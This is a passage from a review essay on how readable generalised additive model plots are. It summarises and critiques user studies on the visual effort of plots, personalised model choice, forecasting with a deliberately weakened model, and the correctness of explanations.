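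Researchers compared simplified GAMs with full GAMs and simple linear models in a study with 398 users. They report that the simplified models can reduce mental load without reducing accuracy. NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* reports that users read the simplified plots faster than full GAM plots and remembered them more easily.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked for a formula that predicts how hard a curve feels to read. They fitted three kinds of GAM to 20 real datasets, selected 144 of the resulting plots, and removed the labels so that participants could not use knowledge of the subject. On an online platform, 57 people rated the plots for mental effort from 1 to 9, with at least 12 people rating each plot. Another 26 people were excluded beforehand because they failed a short test of reading line graphs.

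The best predictor was the number of kinks, the researchers' name for turning points:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The formula gives 3.9 for a curve with four kinks, 4.4 for one with six and 7.1 for one with 50. Because of the logarithm, the first kink adds almost one point, while the twelfth adds only 0.1.

The researchers say that this explains 86.4% of the variation in users' ratings, but that figure is for each plot's average rating. Individual judgements were harder to predict. When people had to say which of two plots took more effort, the kink count matched their answer 75% of the time, contradicted it 16% of the time and was tied in the remaining cases. The total length of the curve did slightly better, matching 78% of the time. The number of visual chunks explained 85.7% of the variation in average ratings, only slightly less than kinks did. This is unsurprising,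 because Abdul and colleagues define chunks so that a curve has one more chunk than it has kinks.

The ratings are self-reports, and a plot that feels easy to read could still mislead. The researchers mention a preliminary analysis in which more people misread values from the plots with higher predicted effort. But reading a value from an unlabelled curve is much simpler than deciding whether a bump in a patient's risk is real.

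### Letting each reader have a different model

If readers want different amounts of detail, an analyst could give each of them a different model from several that are about equally accurate. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* tried this with 108 people with at least two years of management experience, who played managers at a bike rental company.

The researchers trained 92 EBMs, each explaining at least 83% of the variation in rentals. The models differed in which attributes they left out, how many heat maps they included, how fine their steps were and which curves had to be monotonic. Participants rated several models for helpfulness. An algorithm used these ratings to choose a final model for 53 participants, while the other 55 got one at random. Everyone then wrote five insights for the business.

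The 53 people ended up with 44 different models. The researchers take this as evidence that readers have distinct needs, but giving each person one of the 92 models at random would produce about 40 different ones on average. The ratings are better evidence because many people consistently liked or disliked particular settings, although a handful of ratings can look consistent by luck. People also shared some tastes. For example, almost everyone disliked models in which only the curve for wind speed had to be monotonic.

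Personal models made no measurable difference to people's insights, which averaged 1.82 out of 6, compared with 1.88 for people with random models. Both groups gave their models almost identical high ratings for usefulness. The marking scheme rewarded specific, business-related insights that combined several attributes, so a low score doesn't show that someone misread the plots. But most insights only described the plots, so people can find a model very useful and still learn little from it that they can act on.

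Even if personal models had helped, two managers in the same company could see different curves for wind speed and each treat their own as a fact about customers. A manager who prefers one bike-rental model to another doesn't necessarily know how wind affects rentals.

### Forecasting with a deliberately weakened model

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether curves improve a person's own predictions. In the study, 42 professionals forecast hourly bike rentals with the help of an EBM. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. They told participants that it was imperfect.

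The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants forecast 16 cases while looking at the model's predictions and curves. Half were cases that the model predicted badly. After each forecast, they saw the true number of rentals.
2. During this stage, one group could ask questions of an assistant based on a large language model, and the other could consult written questions and answers.
3. Participants then forecast a comparable set of new cases for money, without help or feedback. Afterwards they answered multiple-choice questions about how the model works and where it goes wrong.

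| Measure | Chance or model alone | Chat assistant | Written guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecasting error, in rentals | 121 (model) | 101 | 98 |
| Questions about how the model works | 20% (chance) | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 17% (chance) | 34% | 31% |

Both groups clearly beat the model, but the curves may not be the reason. Most people already know that few customers want to cycle in strong wind, and the feedback would have helped participants correct the model even without the curves. Their low scores on where the model goes wrong suggest that they hadn't learned much about its faults. All the participants saw the curves, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers plan a larger study that varies the curves, the assistance and the feedback.

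The model also failed on half of the cases participants learned from, which is unusually often. Someone who learned to distrust it would do well in this experiment but might do worse than the model in ordinary use, where most of its predictions are good. Kaur and colleagues describe the opposite danger, citing an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which too much detail about a model could lead people to follow it when it was wrong.

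The result for the chat assistant is less conclusive than the researchers suggest. They say they wouldn't expect it to change much even with a far larger sample, but their reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals better than the written guide to about 15 worse. Participants beat the model by only 21 rentals, so the assistant could still be quite a lot better or worse than the guide.

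### Exact explanations that people don't understand

The main appeal of additive models is that their curves describe the computation exactly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much exactness helps, using coloured highlights on a line graph instead of GAM curves.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw artificial time series that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A series belonged to class A if it had a peak in one short stretch and to class B if it had a valley there, but random ups and downs made the stretch hard to spot. The highlights marked where to look. They covered exactly the right stretch for one group, but the researchers shifted them for the other three groups so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision in 20 new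 cases.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Predicted the AI's decision correctly | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so exact highlights helped, but many people who saw them still stayed close to chance. In that group, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Some of the other 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words.

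People's own impressions were a poor guide to their performance. When the highlights were exact, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, and 37% still agreed when the overlap was 55%, although that group was barely better than guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlights were exact, but in most other cases there was almost no correlation.

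GAM curves should be easier to use than these highlights, because a curve shows the direction and size of an effect, while a highlight only shows where to look. The 69% is therefore not an estimate of how well people would understand a GAM. But with GAMs too, a completely accurate explanation can still leave the reader with a good deal to work out.

Correcting for guessing makes the scores in these studies easier to compare. The last column below is the share of questions that people must have known if they guessed at random on the rest.

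| Test | Participants | Correct | By guessing | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about risk plots | 12 doctors | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| How the bike model works | 42 professionals | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| Where the bike model goes wrong | 42 professionals | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| The AI's decision, with exact highlights | 51 graduates | 69% | 50% | 38% |

The questions differ in difficulty, so the gaps between rows are only a rough guide. But participants did best on the task closest to reading a plot and worst on finding a model's faults, even though finding faults is a large part of why people want readable models.

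Baer and colleagues used an AI that always decided correctly, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the data. They suggest varying these two kinds of correctness separately. This would be the most useful experiment for GAMs, because the asthma curve exactly describes a model that hospitals shouldn't follow.

### Smoother curves and real jumps

Simplifying a curve can remove a feature that the reader needs to see. A smooth spline would blur the spike at age 38 in Kaur and colleagues' data, just as it blurred the drop at 332 in the intensive care records. But seven of the eleven data scientists failed to question the spike even when the curve showed it, so a jagged curve doesn't guarantee that a reader will find the fault.

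Under the kink formula, a curve that only rises has no kinks, however abruptly it jumps. A drop that recovers, like the one at 332, adds two. This raises the predicted effort by 1.5 points on an otherwise simple curve, but by only 0.2 on a curve that already has ten kinks. An anomaly therefore adds little to the predicted effort of reading a jagged curve, though it is probably harder to spot there.

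Kruschel and colleagues suggest that developers use the formula to adjust their models during training. This is risky if the software counts all kinks regardless of their cause, because it would remove the two at 332 as readily as two caused by noise. A limit on kinks would be safer if the software also reported which ones it removed and how many cases lay there.

Accuracy may not reveal that a model has lost something important. In an example for *dnamite* (2025), a software package for NAMs, forcing the curves for age and two measures of consciousness to be monotonic lowered the AUC only from 0.852 to 0.848. This small drop shows that the constraints do little harm to performance on average, but a fault that affects a few patients would hardly change the AUC either.

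*ParamBoost* (2026), which builds smooth curves from cubic pieces, also reports a modest loss of accuracy after constraining how travel time affects people's choice of transport. It started from the assumption that the curves for bus and rail would be convex, found that the data didn't support this, and required concave ones instead. Checking the assumption against the data was sensible, but a reader who sees only the final curves can't tell that the software was required to make them concave.

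Reducing the number of curves can hurt a model's performance more than smoothing them. To make their model short enough for doctors to review, Hegselmann and colleagues cut the number of attributes from 714 to 34, which lowered the AUC from 0.872 to about 0.85. Dropping all but 34 of the 561 possible heat maps then made almost no difference. In a study of *Gamut*, an interactive GAM display, professional data scientists often had to balance simplicity against completeness and adapted their explanations to the audience.

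An analyst could combine versions by showing a smooth curve for everyday reading and marking where a more detailed curve departs from it, along with the number of cases there. It is an open question whether people would use the marks, or whether they would find more faults in Koike's single hills and valleys than in an ordinary EBM. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in a dataset, giving readers smooth, stepped or marked curves at random, and counting the faults they find and the real effects they wrongly reject.
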